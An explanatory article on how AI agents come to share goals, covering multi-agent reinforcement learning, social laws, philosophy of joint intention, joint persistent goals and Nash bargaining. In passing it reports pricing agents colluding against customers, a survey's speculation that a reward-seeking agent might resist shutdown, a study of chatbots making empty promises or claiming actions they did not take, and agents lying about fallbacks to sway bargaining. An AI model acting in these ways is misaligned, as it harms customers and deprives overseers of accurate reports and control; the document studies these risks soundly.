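# How AI agents could form shared goals and values, and how this differs from giving them fixed ones

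## What is the difference between giving agents a common goal and letting them form one?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings gave the classic version of this definition in 1995. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) gives the simple example of a thermostat, which reads the temperature, compares it with the set point and turns the heater on or off. Warehouse robots are also agents, as are the programs that companies now build around large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text) to write software or run errands online. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in the same environment and affect one another.

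A goal is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about, such as a parcel being in room 12. A value is a longer-lasting standard by which an agent ranks goals and outcomes. "People's safety before speed" is a value because it applies to this parcel and to every later one. In *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a survey of systems built on language models, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) say that designers can embed values explicitly and that agents can also "internalize" them through interaction.

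Now suppose that several agents pursue the same goal. People may have set its content before the agents began to act, which makes it a given goal. Or the content may have come out of the agents' own agreement, learning or influence on one another, which makes it a formed goal. An observer who only watches the agents work may be unable to tell which it is. Four questions help:

1. Who set the content of the goal: a designer or user, or the agents between them?
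2. When? Before the agents started, or while they were running?
3. Do the agents pursue it for itself, or as a means to something else they are after?
4. Who may revise it?

According to *Alignment as a Dynamic Process*, most learning systems have aims that come from outside and stay fixed, so the safety problem is to pick the right aims before switching the system on. If an agent's aims can change during its lifetime, a good first choice is no longer enough. The designer then needs what the abstract calls a "meta-function", which steers the developing aims towards an equilibrium in which the agent behaves as human values require.

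### A goal written as a number

The plainest given goal is a score. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. In the cooperative multi-agent version, the designer writes one reward function and every agent receives the same number from it, the common reward. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, sets the problem out formally as a "decentralised partially observable Markov decision process", or Dec-POMDP. Its parts are:

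- a set of n agents;
- a set S of states of the world, which the agents cannot see directly;
- a set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i, where one choice from every agent makes up a joint action **a**;
- a transition function T(s, **a**, s′), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take **a**;
- a set of observations for each agent, and a function that gives the probability of each combination of observations;
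- one reward function R(s, **a**), which turns a state and a joint action into a number;
- a horizon H (the number of steps) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Each agent has a policy πᵢ, a mapping from what it has observed and done so far to its next action. Training searches for the joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ) with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, **a**ₜ) ]

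The actions and policies have a subscript for the agent, but the reward function R does not, because all the agents share it. The common goal consists only of this shared reward. For example, if two robots must carry a crate to a loading dock, and the reward is 1 when the crate arrives and 0 otherwise, both receive the 1 even if one of them did nothing for half the time.

Agents given a fixed goal still have a lot to learn. If two agents each have two possible actions and two possible observations over four steps, then by Amato's way of counting each has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible deterministic policies, which makes about 4.3 billion pairs. Finding an optimal solution is NEXP-complete, so the effort grows roughly doubly exponentially in the worst case. Designers therefore often pool all the agents' information during training and let each agent act on its own observations afterwards. If every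 agent can see the whole state, the problem becomes an ordinary single-agent one, and the designer can solve it centrally and give each agent its part.

Giving agents a common goal is still standard. *Coordination Matters* (2026) and *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both start from a Dec-POMDP in which all agents share one reward.

Developers usually give language-model agents a common goal in words. For example, a developer might set up a planner, an executor and a reviewer to produce a piece of code. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such agents have different functions but no objectives of their own, so the smallest unit that acts independently is the whole system. It contrasts them with traders in a market who each want to maximise profit. The traders' goals have the same content,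 but they are parallel rather than shared, because each trader can pursue its own profit at the others' expense.

### Rules set in advance and rules that emerge

Designers can also coordinate agents without giving them a common goal. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. Having one person program all the robots was unrealistic, and leaving every encounter to negotiation or a central controller risked swamping the system. The paper proposes a social law, a restriction on actions that every programmer obeys and can count on the others to obey. For example, if all robots keep to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without having to negotiate.

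A social law is a set of pairs (a, φ), where a is an action and φ is a condition that prohibits it. "Do not move left if you are in an odd-numbered row" is one such pair. The robots keep their separate destinations, and the law only restricts how they get there.

How much a rule narrows agents' choices makes a large difference. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove this for robots on a grid of n by n cells. Their first traffic law is for robots that cannot sense one another, and it makes them all snake through the entire grid in one fixed circuit. The robots never collide, but on a 100 by 100 grid one may need nearly 10,000 steps to reach a neighbouring cell. The second law is for robots that can detect immediate neighbours, and it lets them plan their own routes. It lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the first, with first-come, first-served junctions and special rules inside each block. If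 the grid is large and the robots few, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes about t + 2n under this law, so a trip of length n takes about three times as long.

All of this assumes that agents obey the laws they are given. Tennenholtz (1998) himself pointed out that when each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational for an agent to follow.

A designer also cannot foresee every choice that agents will face. In *On the emergence of social conventions* (1997), Shoham and Tennenholtz describe manufacturing robots that have run for five years when a new kind of part arrives. A robot can assemble it with either of two attachment widgets, but two robots that use different ones incur a high cost when they have to join their parts. The widgets came on the market only three years ago, so the designer could not have told the robots to use widget A, but could have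 given them a general rule for learning from experience.

Shoham and Tennenholtz study a rule called "highest cumulative reward". Agents meet in random pairs, and in the simplest game both get +1 if they chose the same option and −1 if they did not. An agent switches options whenever the other option has earned it a higher total over a recent stretch of encounters. For example, if a robot used widget A in its only encounter so far and its partner used B, its totals are −1 for A and 0 for B, so it switches to B. Although no agent sees the whole population, Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that enough encounters can bring the probability of everyone settling on the same option arbitrarily close to 1, and that the agents never leave that option afterwards. The result is a convention, a regular way of acting that each agent follows because the others do, even though another would have worked as well.

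Agents can need many encounters to reach agreement, and the number grows at least in proportion to n log n for n agents. In simulations with 100 agents and 800 encounters per run, more than 85% of the agents settled on one option in 3,010 of 4,000 runs. That rose to 3,298 runs when agents erased their memory each time they changed option, presumably because old experience is misleading in a population that keeps changing. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, the same rule led to cooperation in theory but was too slow for most practical uses. The proof of eventual agreement is therefore little guide to how well the method works in a particular game.

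Here is how the four questions come out for the three designs.

| | Common reward | Designed social law | Emergent convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the content? | The designer | The designer, though each robot has its own destinations | The agents, under a learning rule that the designer wrote |
| When? | Before training | Before the robots run | While they run |
| End or means? | End: nothing in the set-up ranks above the score | Means to safe and quick travel | Means to a higher payoff |
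| Who may revise it? | The designer | The designer, for all robots at once | Nobody by decision |

### Two meanings of "alignment"

Writers on this subject use "alignment" for two different things, which causes a fair amount of confusion. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, trace the split to two research communities. People who study multi-agent systems mean that the agents' objectives fit one another. People who study AI safety mean that a system's conduct fits human intentions and values. (Carichon and colleagues add a third notion, "preferential" alignment, for the differing wishes of particular users and stakeholders.)

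Agents can be aligned with one another without being aligned with people, and vice versa. Carichon and colleagues cite a study by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which pricing agents built on language models came to set prices above the competitive level. The agents worked well together, but at the customers' expense. Conversely, two assistants may each serve a decent user faithfully and still clash over the last appointment at a clinic.

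A group of agents can be "aligned" in the multi-agent sense whether their common objective was given to them or they formed it themselves, and whether or not that objective is good.

### One earthquake, worked twice

Carichon and colleagues use disaster relief as an example. After an earthquake, four AI agents have to get medical aid delivered. They act for a humanitarian NGO, two national governments and a commercial logistics provider, and they negotiate over airspace, routes and supplies. The NGO wants aid to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the logistics firm cares about costs and its contracts. In the original version, all four agents already share the high-level objective of effective aid delivery, but secondary objectives such as profit, publicity and political leverage bring them into conflict. The example doesn't specify where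 the shared objective came from, so the agents could have been given it or could have formed it themselves.

Suppose first that the agents are given a common goal. Before the first flight, the four organisations appoint a relief coordinator, who instructs every agent to deliver as many tonnes of medical supplies as possible within 72 hours and to put this above all other instructions. The agents still bargain, but only about how to do this. A government's agent that would rather serve its own citizens first has to give way. Because the instruction counts only tonnes, which are easiest to deliver to an undamaged airport, the four agents may coordinate perfectly and still pile up supplies there while a cut-off valley gets none. Only the coordinator can correct the instruction, and has to notice the problem first.

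Without the coordinator, each agent starts with only the instructions of its own principal, the body it acts for. The NGO's agent proposes supplying districts by need alone, and both governments' agents refuse. The logistics agent works out that a single hub would cut everyone's costs. After some rounds of negotiation, they agree to supply the three worst-hit districts first, including at least one in each country, through one hub. None of the four principals wrote that goal. The agents set it during the operation, and they can agree to change it unless a principal has kept a veto. For most of them, the goal is a means of serving their principals. The logistics agent accepts it because it fits the contracts, and the governments' agents accept it because it gets supplies to some of their citizens early. This makes the goal fragile, since an agent has reason to abandon it once it stops serving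 its principal.

Agents can also form a bad goal. The governments control the airspace, and their agents might trade flight permissions for priority until a district that neither government cares about drops off the list. All four agents would then fully agree on a plan that fails the people who need it most. Carichon and colleagues warn that agents that attend only to fitting their objectives together will end up acting against human values. This warning applies whether the agents are given a common goal or form one themselves.

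### Why the difference is one of degree

Most real systems would not fit either version neatly. A final goal rarely specifies what an agent should do next, so the agent has to find subgoals that nobody gave it. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) describes this as the basic difficulty of multi-agent planning, where agents have to work towards a common goal yet be autonomous enough to solve local problems themselves. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) goes further and describes an AI system that has one standing objective, to learn from, interact with and understand its environment, and that keeps generating new goals as circumstances change. The paper proposes how such a system could work but does not demonstrate one.

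Agents can form shared subgoals even when their final goal is entirely given. In the version with the coordinator, if the hub airport runs short of fuel, one agent might start to buy fuel and tell the others. They plan their flights around this supply, and before long each agent counts on the rest to keep the airport supplied. "Keep the hub fuelled" is now a common goal that the agents formed themselves. It might even outlast its purpose, if the agents keep hoarding fuel after the roads have reopened.

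Some subgoals would be harmful, not just wasteful. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the possibility that agents could develop subgoals nobody intended, and suggests that an agent bent on maximising its reward might plan to stop people from switching it off. This suggestion rests more on the reasoning that an agent can't earn reward once it is switched off than on anything observed.

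Goals that agents form always contain something given. The widget robots chose their widget, but people supplied the learning rule and the payoff. Lee and colleagues count an agent as autonomous even when a user has given it a high-level goal, as long as the agent does most of the deciding. Zeng and colleagues use the term "bottom-up" for the approach in which a system learns values from records of human behaviour. These values are hard to classify as given or formed, because their content comes from people but none of those people chose it for the system.

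It seems more useful, then, to ask the four questions about each goal and subgoal than to sort whole systems into two categories. Engineers could build some of these checks into a system. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a structured record of each candidate goal's origin, priority, scope of authorisation and completion conditions. A system with such a record can detect when someone has changed a goal without permission, but the record cannot settle which values the system ought to have. In the relief operation, the record would need an entry for the fuel as well as one for the coordinator's instruction.

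## When is a goal shared, and not merely the same in each agent?

Knowing where each agent's goal came from doesn't settle whether the agents share it. In 1990 the philosopher John Searle illustrated this with two imagined classes of business-school graduates. Both have learned Adam Smith's theory that people who pursue their own interests end up benefiting everyone, as if guided by an invisible hand. In the first class, each graduate sets out to get rich in order to help humanity, and believes that the others are doing the same. In the second, the graduates meet on graduation day and make a pact to help humanity by each getting rich. The two classes might act identically for the next forty years, but Searle held that only the class with the pact acts collectively.

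Searle was replying to Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, who had tried to explain joint action in terms of ordinary individual intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* entry, they held that someone takes part in a joint action if she intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success are met, and believes that the group's members mutually believe this. A mutual belief is one that all of them hold, all believe the others hold, and so on.

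The graduates without a pact seem to meet all these conditions, but their goals are only parallel. Each has the same goal but no commitment to the others. If one graduate decides that she would help humanity more as a nurse, she can change careers without explaining herself to the others. If she had made the pact, she would owe them an explanation, because they are counting on her. Agents share a goal when each counts on the others and is answerable to them.

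### Four accounts of what the pact adds

Searle thought that people who act together have a special kind of intention, a "we-intention", which is more than a set of individual intentions plus beliefs about other people. He placed it in each individual's mind because he rejected the idea of group minds. Someone can therefore have a we-intention while wrongly believing that others share it. For example, a passer-by might push a stalled car, believing that he and another man are pushing it together, when the other man is only leaning on it to stretch his calves.

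Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, objects that positing a special kind of intention mostly labels the problem rather than solving it. If you are pushing a car and a stranger joins in, you gain some beliefs about the stranger, but it seems implausible that your intention becomes a different kind. Searle's fuller account offers a partial reply. He analyses an ordinary intention as one to do B by means of A, such as firing a gun by pulling the trigger. A we-intention has the same structure, except that B is something the group does. When two cooks make a hollandaise sauce, each intends that they make it together by means of his own part, which is stirring for one and pouring for the other.

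Ludwig grants that this makes we-intentions less mysterious but offers a counterexample. Three inmates of three distant institutions each dream that an angel orders them to help blow up the Golden Gate Bridge with partners they will never meet. All three escape, happen to plant their explosives on the same day, and detonate them at about the same time. Each has an intention of the right form, and together they destroy the bridge, but they do not intentionally destroy it together. Searle's account describes what goes on in each participant but leaves out how the participants must be connected.

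Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, supplies that connection using only ordinary intentions. Each of us intends *that we* paint the house, and intends to do it in a way that fits the other's intentions and plans. If I plan to paint it green all over and you plan to paint it purple, we don't yet share an intention. Our more detailed plans have to mesh, meaning that we could carry them all out together. Each of us also has to intend that they mesh, so that we would fix a clash if one came up. Since I intend to fit my plans to yours, a plan of mine that clashes with yours is also inconsistent with my own intention, so ordinary consistency requires me to resolve the clash.

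*Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) limits its account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the rest. The account covers a sung duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. In the earthquake example, it would fit the four agents that negotiate as equals better than the four that take orders from a relief coordinator.

David Velleman raised a difficulty with "I intend that we paint the house". Intending something normally means settling whether it will happen, but if the activity is really shared, I can't settle it alone. Bratman replies that I can intend something that depends on factors outside my control if I can reasonably predict them. For example, I can intend to work on my tan this afternoon if the forecast is sunny. It's a little odd to treat a partner's choices as something to forecast, though predicting what someone will do doesn't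 make their action any less free. Velleman's own solution is for each person to intend the activity on condition that the others do too, but if every intention is conditional on the others, it is unclear whether anything has been settled.

Margaret Gilbert holds that the pact creates a joint commitment. The commitment begins when each person openly expresses readiness to be committed with the others, and it ends only when all of them agree to end it. In her best-known example, Jack and Sue are walking together. If Jack walks so fast that Sue can't keep up, Sue is entitled to rebuke him, and Gilbert infers that he had an obligation to her all along. She concludes that no set of personal intentions adds up to a shared one. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, she also argues that people can share an intention without each having a matching personal intention.

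Bratman answers with the example of a pillager and a lazy plunderer who raid a village together. They share an intention, he argues, but the plunderer surely has no obligation to loot harder. Gilbert replies that he does, though not a moral one, and that such obligations bind even people whose partners coerced them into joining. Many philosophers also find Gilbert's rule that nobody may withdraw without the others' consent too strong. Abraham Roth has suggested a weaker version, in which any participant can change or end the shared intention when circumstances change, and the others go along unless they think this was a mistake. The weaker version looks much safer for AI agents, because under Gilbert's rule an organisation that wanted to pull its agent out of a joint project would need the other agents' consent.

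Tuomela later changed his mind and developed a theory of the "we-mode". People act in the we-mode when they act for a reason that belongs to the group and that they all share. Because the group has made the goal its own, the goal is satisfied for one member only if it is satisfied for all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers an apparent counterexample, in which members of rival parties pass a law together although each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable. A defender of Tuomela can reply that the legislators cooperate, but in a weaker way than the we-mode requires. Some private motives also plausibly rule out sharing a goal altogether. If I join a project mainly to get control over you, it's doubtful that we are doing it together.

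The relief agents that negotiated their own goal each accepted it for their own principal's reasons. Bratman could count that as a shared intention if each agent intends the operation to succeed and will adjust its plans to the others', but Tuomela's full we-mode would exclude it. Agents that act for different principals will rarely share all their reasons, so Bratman's and Gilbert's conditions look more useful for them.

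### Joint persistent goals

In the same years, computer scientists wanted a definition precise enough to guide the design of cooperating machines. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) and *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) both start by contrasting ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate through signs and rules, but only drivers in a convoy are a team.

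A single agent x has a *persistent goal* to bring about p if it believes that p is false, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true or never will be. The agent may have a reason q for the goal, such as a larger goal that p serves, and it may drop the goal if it comes to believe that q no longer holds.

Levesque and colleagues show that we can't define a shared goal by treating two agents as one big agent and writing "mutually believe" wherever the single-agent definition has "believe". Suppose x learns privately that p is impossible. A rational agent has to give up a goal it believes to be impossible, so the two agents no longer both want p. But the new definition requires them to keep wanting p until they *mutually* believe it is impossible, and y hasn't heard yet.

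The solution is to let teammates expect a bit less of each other. Agent x has a *weak goal* to bring about p, with respect to its team, if one of these is true:

- x wants p and doesn't believe that the matter is closed;
- x believes that p is already true, and has the goal of making this mutually believed;
- x believes that p can never be true, and has the goal of making this mutually believed;
- x believes that p has become irrelevant, because q no longer holds, and has the goal of making this mutually believed.

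The 1990 definition has only the first three cases, and handles irrelevance through q. Peter Stone, in lecture slides on joint commitment, lists all four. Agents x and y then have a *joint persistent goal* to bring about p, relative to q, when:

1. they mutually believe that p is false;
2. they mutually believe that each of them wants p to become true;
3. until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds, they continue to mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal.

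With MB for mutual belief, MG for the mutual goal in clause 2, WMG for the mutual belief in weak goals in clause 3, and □ for "from now on", this becomes:

JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ UNTIL( [MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q)], WMG(p) )

Levesque and colleagues prove that agents with a joint persistent goal each have p as an individual persistent goal too. This answers a puzzle that Searle had raised. If joint intentions are more than a sum of individual ones, where do the individual ones come from, given that only individuals act? Here they follow from the joint commitment. (On this point the theory differs from Gilbert's, which allows shared intentions without matching personal ones.)

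Levesque and colleagues also prove that an agent that privately learns p is true or impossible acquires a new persistent goal, which is to make this mutually believed. If p is impossible, the joint commitment to p is, strictly speaking, over at that moment, because one party no longer wants it. The agent still has a duty to tell the other until it does so. They compare this with a contract, where each party must do the work and also be prepared to show the other that it is done.

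A *joint intention* is a joint persistent goal to carry out an action while mutually believing throughout that the agents are doing it. This explains why people who lift something together say "ready" at the start and "uh-huh" along the way. An agent with a joint intention doesn't have to do its part if the others can't do theirs. For example, if my partner can't lift her end of a piano, I have no reason to lift mine.

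### Two drivers, with and without a joint goal

Levesque and colleagues use the example of a convoy in which driver A leads the way until driver B knows how to get home. Suppose the drivers' goals are only parallel. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this.

This can go wrong in several ways. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he drops his goal as impossible and speeds off, leaving B puzzled. If B recognises a street and knows the rest of the way, she has achieved her goal and pulls over, and A doesn't know why. The possibility of such private discoveries causes trouble even when neither driver makes one. Suppose B pulls over with engine trouble. A no longer sees her in his mirror, concludes that she must know her way by now, and drives on. Even if A would stop for her, B may not know this, and may keep driving a failing car for fear of losing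 him.

If the same drivers have a joint persistent goal and B's engine fails, she pulls over and A goes back for her. He has to assume that she still needs him, because she hasn't signalled that she knows her way. B can stop safely because she knows he will assume this. If B recognises a street, she gains the goal of telling A, so she flashes her lights and waits for him to acknowledge the signal. If A gets lost, he stops and tells her. These courtesies all follow from the joint commitment, so the drivers don't have to negotiate each one.

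The convoy also gives a test for telling shared goals from parallel ones. When one agent privately learns that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless, it can stop if its goal was merely parallel to the others', but if the goal was shared, it still has to tell them. Two groups that behave identically while everything goes well can act differently at this point, as the two graduating classes would.

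A drawback of this commitment is that an agent has to keep working on p even if it suspects that its partner has given up. Levesque and colleagues argue that this is rational because the agent can count on its partner to tell it if the work is futile, and because the project would collapse if everyone quit at the first doubt. They compare this with the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection hurts both players.

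Two limits matter more for machines. Levesque and colleagues assume that the agents can always reach the mutual belief they need, but this is strictly impossible over a channel that can lose messages, because whoever sends the last confirmation never knows whether it arrived. Designers can work around this with the reason q, for instance by having it expire at a fixed time, but the agents must have agreed on that time in advance.

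Suspicion is the other limit. If one party doubts the other's goals, or merely believes that the other thinks it has such doubts, the two have no mutual belief and so no joint commitment, even if they have signed an agreement. Levesque and colleagues note that international treaties usually depend on verification for this reason. They define a true commitment but acknowledge that the definition gives no way to recognise one or avoid being deceived.

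### SharedPlans

A joint persistent goal sets when agents may stop but leaves mostly open how they divide up the work. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) addresses that division. It revises the "SharedPlans" model, which Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner had developed to explain how people collaborate in conversation. The earlier version broke every joint activity directly into actions by single agents, did not commit agents to their partners' success, and could not properly handle agents that knew only part of how to do the job.

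In the revised version, a group has a collaborative plan for an action when it has:

1. mutual belief in a recipe for the action, which may be incomplete;
2. individual intentions that the group's action be done, and that the other members succeed in their parts;
3. individual or collaborative plans for the parts.

In Grosz and Kraus's main example, Kate and Dan agree to cook dinner. Kate will make an appetiser, Dan will make lasagne, and they will make dessert together. Kate doesn't need to know Dan's recipe, but she needs to avoid using the only suitable pan when he needs it, and to tell him if she sees a clash coming. They both need to know the details of the dessert. They can also start cooking before their plan is complete. Kate may decide on mushroom puffs before she chooses a recipe, and they may later hand the dessert to somebody else.

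This differs from a mere division of labour because each partner intends that the other succeed. If Kate cares only about the appetiser, she has no reason to leave the pan for Dan. Grosz and Kraus get this result without Searle's irreducible we-intentions. Everything in their model reduces to the beliefs and intentions of individual agents. They argue that the model meets Bratman's conditions for shared cooperative activity, and they consider it more general than the account of Levesque and colleagues.

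Both theories have been used to build systems, though neither is itself a program. Grosz and Kraus offer theirs as a specification for people who design agents, and researchers used it to build a dialogue system. Nicholas Jennings adapted the joint-intention approach for industrial multi-agent systems. According to Grosz and Kraus, his work showed that explicit models of joint intention help when agents have incomplete information and face unpredictable events, roughly as the convoy does.

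### Where the goal comes from is another matter

All these theories describe what it is to hold a goal together, but they explain much less about how the agents came to have it. Levesque and colleagues start with a given proposition p. Kate and Dan make many decisions, but only after they have agreed to make dinner. Gilbert comes closest to explaining where a shared goal comes from, because she describes the open expressions of readiness that bring a joint commitment into force. But people can express readiness for any project, including one that someone else chose for them.

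A goal can be parallel or shared, whether it was given to the agents or formed by them.

| | Parallel | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| **Given** | Trading agents whose owners each tell them to maximise profit | Two drivers whose employer sends them out as a convoy, and who commit to keeping each other informed |
| **Formed** | Robots that have each learned to use widget A because the others do | Relief agents that agree to supply three districts first and to tell one another if a route closes |

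A common reward doesn't by itself determine whether agents share a goal or merely each have the same one. If sharing information raises the score, the agents may well learn to do it, but nothing in the reward function makes one agent answerable to another. In the crate example, a robot that discovers that the loading dock is closed will tell its partner only if training happened to reward doing so.

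### Could language-model agents meet these conditions?

Whether a goal is shared depends first on whether sharing one requires a mind. Searle held that a mental state must be conscious or be a disposition to produce conscious states, so on his view a system without consciousness couldn't have a we-intention. On a functional reading, an agent has a goal or a commitment if some state of the agent plays the right role in what it goes on to do, whether or not the agent is conscious. Bratman's theory suits this reading because he understands intentions through their role in planning. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, question the philosophical consensus that acting jointly differs from acting side by side because of special states of the agents.

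Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, go further and look only at behaviour. They count a group as a collective agent if we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. Any behaviour is "rational" for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, so this test alone would be too easy to satisfy. They therefore also define a non-trivial agent, whose behaviour changes with its circumstances.

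Their simplest example is a learning system with two parts. A "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" chooses the actions the critic rates highest. The actor aims for a high rating and the critic aims for accurate predictions, so neither aims for the reward itself, but the pair as a whole does.

The example also shows why this approach answers a different question. A group can pursue a goal that its members don't share, or even one that none of them has. In an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, three colleagues will take the train from the airport only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks it fails a different condition, so each would vote against taking it. But each condition passes by two votes to one, so if the group decides by voting on the conditions, it takes the train. Someone can also work in a group without caring about its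 goal, like a physics student on a space-race grant who just wants to pay the mortgage. Jørgensen and colleagues' criterion may show that a set of AI agents is pursuing something as a whole, but it doesn't show that the agents count on one another or are answerable to one another.

For that, the definition of a joint persistent goal is a better guide, and the functional question becomes whether an agent can keep track of the goal's status, keep the goal until the team agrees to end it, and tell the team what it has learned privately. *Agentifying Agentic AI* is sceptical about systems built on language models, arguing that they typically have no explicit commitment mechanism. An observer has to infer their intentions from their behaviour, and their free-form conversation can produce inconsistent commitments. Classical agents, by contrast, store their beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly,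 and exchange messages in formal languages in which a request or a promise has a fixed meaning.

Persistence is the easiest of these requirements to test. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines chatbots that promise to do something later when they have no means of doing it. A bot may say "I'll remind you tomorrow" when it won't run again until the user writes to it. The study gave models 293 requests that could prompt such promises, in set-ups with different tools. When the models had no tools and no information about their own situation, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of responses, either by making an empty promise or by claiming to have done something they hadn't. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4%.

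The frontier model achieved this mostly by declining or asking questions, and much less by using tools that would have let it keep its promises. Every model sometimes promised something it could have done and then didn't call the tool for it. Telling the small models what they could and couldn't do nearly halved their failures where the task was impossible, but made no difference where they had a scheduler. Tang and colleagues tested promises to users rather than to other agents, wrote more than half of the requests from templates, and used GPT-6.1 Sol to judge its own answers as well as the other models', so the exact figures may not carry over to teams of agents. The basic problem would still apply, because an agent that stops running when its turn ends can't go back for a teammate who has broken down, even if it sincerely promised to.

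Much therefore depends on the software around the model. Suppose each of the four relief agents has a memory and a scheduler that wakes it up, and all four have to read and acknowledge a shared status board before every flight. If the NGO's agent learns that the road to a valley is impassable, it posts this, sees the others acknowledge it, and knows that they can see the acknowledgements too. The agents don't need to work through an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, just as two people standing next to each other don't need to when they watch a bridge collapse. The board would do for the agents what standing together does for the two people. It could still fail if an agent skipped a reading or posted something false.

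*Agentifying Agentic AI* suggests a similar division of labour for single agents. Engineers would start with a traditional agent with explicit goals and add a language model to handle the practical details of complex actions. The traditional part would check the results. If this design were extended to a team, the traditional part would store the joint commitment as an entry with a goal, a reason and a list of agents to notify. The model might still write a confusing message to its teammates, but it could no longer drop the goal just by forgetting it.

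## How can agents with different goals agree on a common one?

The theories of teamwork start with agents that already want the same thing, but agents that work for different people often don't. Economists studied how to reach a common goal long before there were AI agents, and two of their methods are still the usual starting points. Both score each possible outcome and choose the one with the highest score, either by adding up how much each party values the outcome or by multiplying how much each party gains compared with having no agreement.

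Both use utilities, numbers that represent how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. Suppose the NGO's agent and one government's agent in the earthquake example must choose between three delivery plans. Plan A sends nearly all the supplies to the cut-off valley, plan B divides them between the valley and the capital, and plan C sends nearly all of them to the capital. The NGO's agent values A, B and C at 10, 6 and 2, and the government's agent values them at 2, 6 and 9. If they don't agree, each runs a small operation of its own, which is worth 2 to the NGO's agent and 1 to the government's.

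### Adding utilities or multiplying gains

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the classic argument for adding. It assumes the following:

- Each member of a group ranks risky prospects by expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.
- The group as a whole also ranks prospects by expected utility.
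- Everyone uses the same probabilities.
- The group follows its members when they are unanimous, including when they are all indifferent. Economists call this the Pareto condition.

It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Roughly, this is because the group has to be indifferent whenever all its members are, so its utility can depend only on theirs. If a coin toss decides between two outcomes, each member's utility for the toss is halfway between its utilities for the two outcomes, and the same must be true of the group's utility. Only a weighted sum, plus a constant, meets this requirement for every possible gamble.

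The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Equal weights seem fair only if a unit of utility means the same for both agents, which we can't learn from their choices. For example, an agent that values the plans at 100, 60 and 20 makes the same choices as one that values them at 10, 6 and 2.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash found a rule that avoids this comparison. He considered two agents that can agree on any of a set of outcomes, or on a lottery between them, and that otherwise get a known fallback. He looked for a rule with these properties:

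- It never selects an outcome if another one is better for one agent and no worse for the other.
- If the two agents are in exactly the same position, they gain equally.
- It makes no difference if we change the units or the zero point of either agent's utilities.
- It makes no difference if an option that the rule didn't select becomes unavailable.

Only one rule has all these properties. It selects the outcome with the largest product of gains, (U₁ − d₁)(U₂ − d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the fallbacks. Here is how the two rules work out for the relief plans, with the NGO's agent first:

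| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 10 and 2 | 6 and 6 | 2 and 9 |
| Equal-weight sum | **12** | **12** | 11 |
| Product of gains | 8 × 1 = 8 | 4 × 5 = **20** | 0 × 8 = 0 |
| Sum, with the NGO agent's utilities multiplied by ten | **102** | 66 | 29 |
| Product, with the same change | 80 × 1 = 80 | 40 × 5 = **200** | 0 × 8 = 0 |
| Product, if the NGO's agent claims a fallback of 5.5 | 4.5 × 1 = **4.5** | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | ruled out |

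The equal-weight sum ranks A and B equally because it doesn't account for how unevenly the agents share the total. Nash's rule selects B. If the agents can also agree on lotteries, it selects one with a 7/8 chance of B and a 1/8 chance of A.

Multiplying the NGO agent's utilities by ten doesn't change its preferences, but A now has the highest sum by a wide margin. Every product grows tenfold, so Nash's rule still selects B.

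Nash's rule has a different weakness, which is that an agent can change the outcome by lying about what it could get on its own. If the NGO's agent falsely claims that it could get 5.5, plan B appears to give it a gain of only 0.5, and the rule selects A. Any claim above 5 has the same effect unless it is so high that no agreement seems worth making. The government's agent still accepts A, because A is worth 2 to it and its own fallback is worth 1.

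An agent can therefore manipulate the sum by exaggerating how much it cares, and it can manipulate Nash's rule by exaggerating how well it would do without a deal. The second lie may be easier to catch, because the other side can ask to see a rival contract or a list of available aircraft. It's much less clear what evidence would show how much an agent cares.

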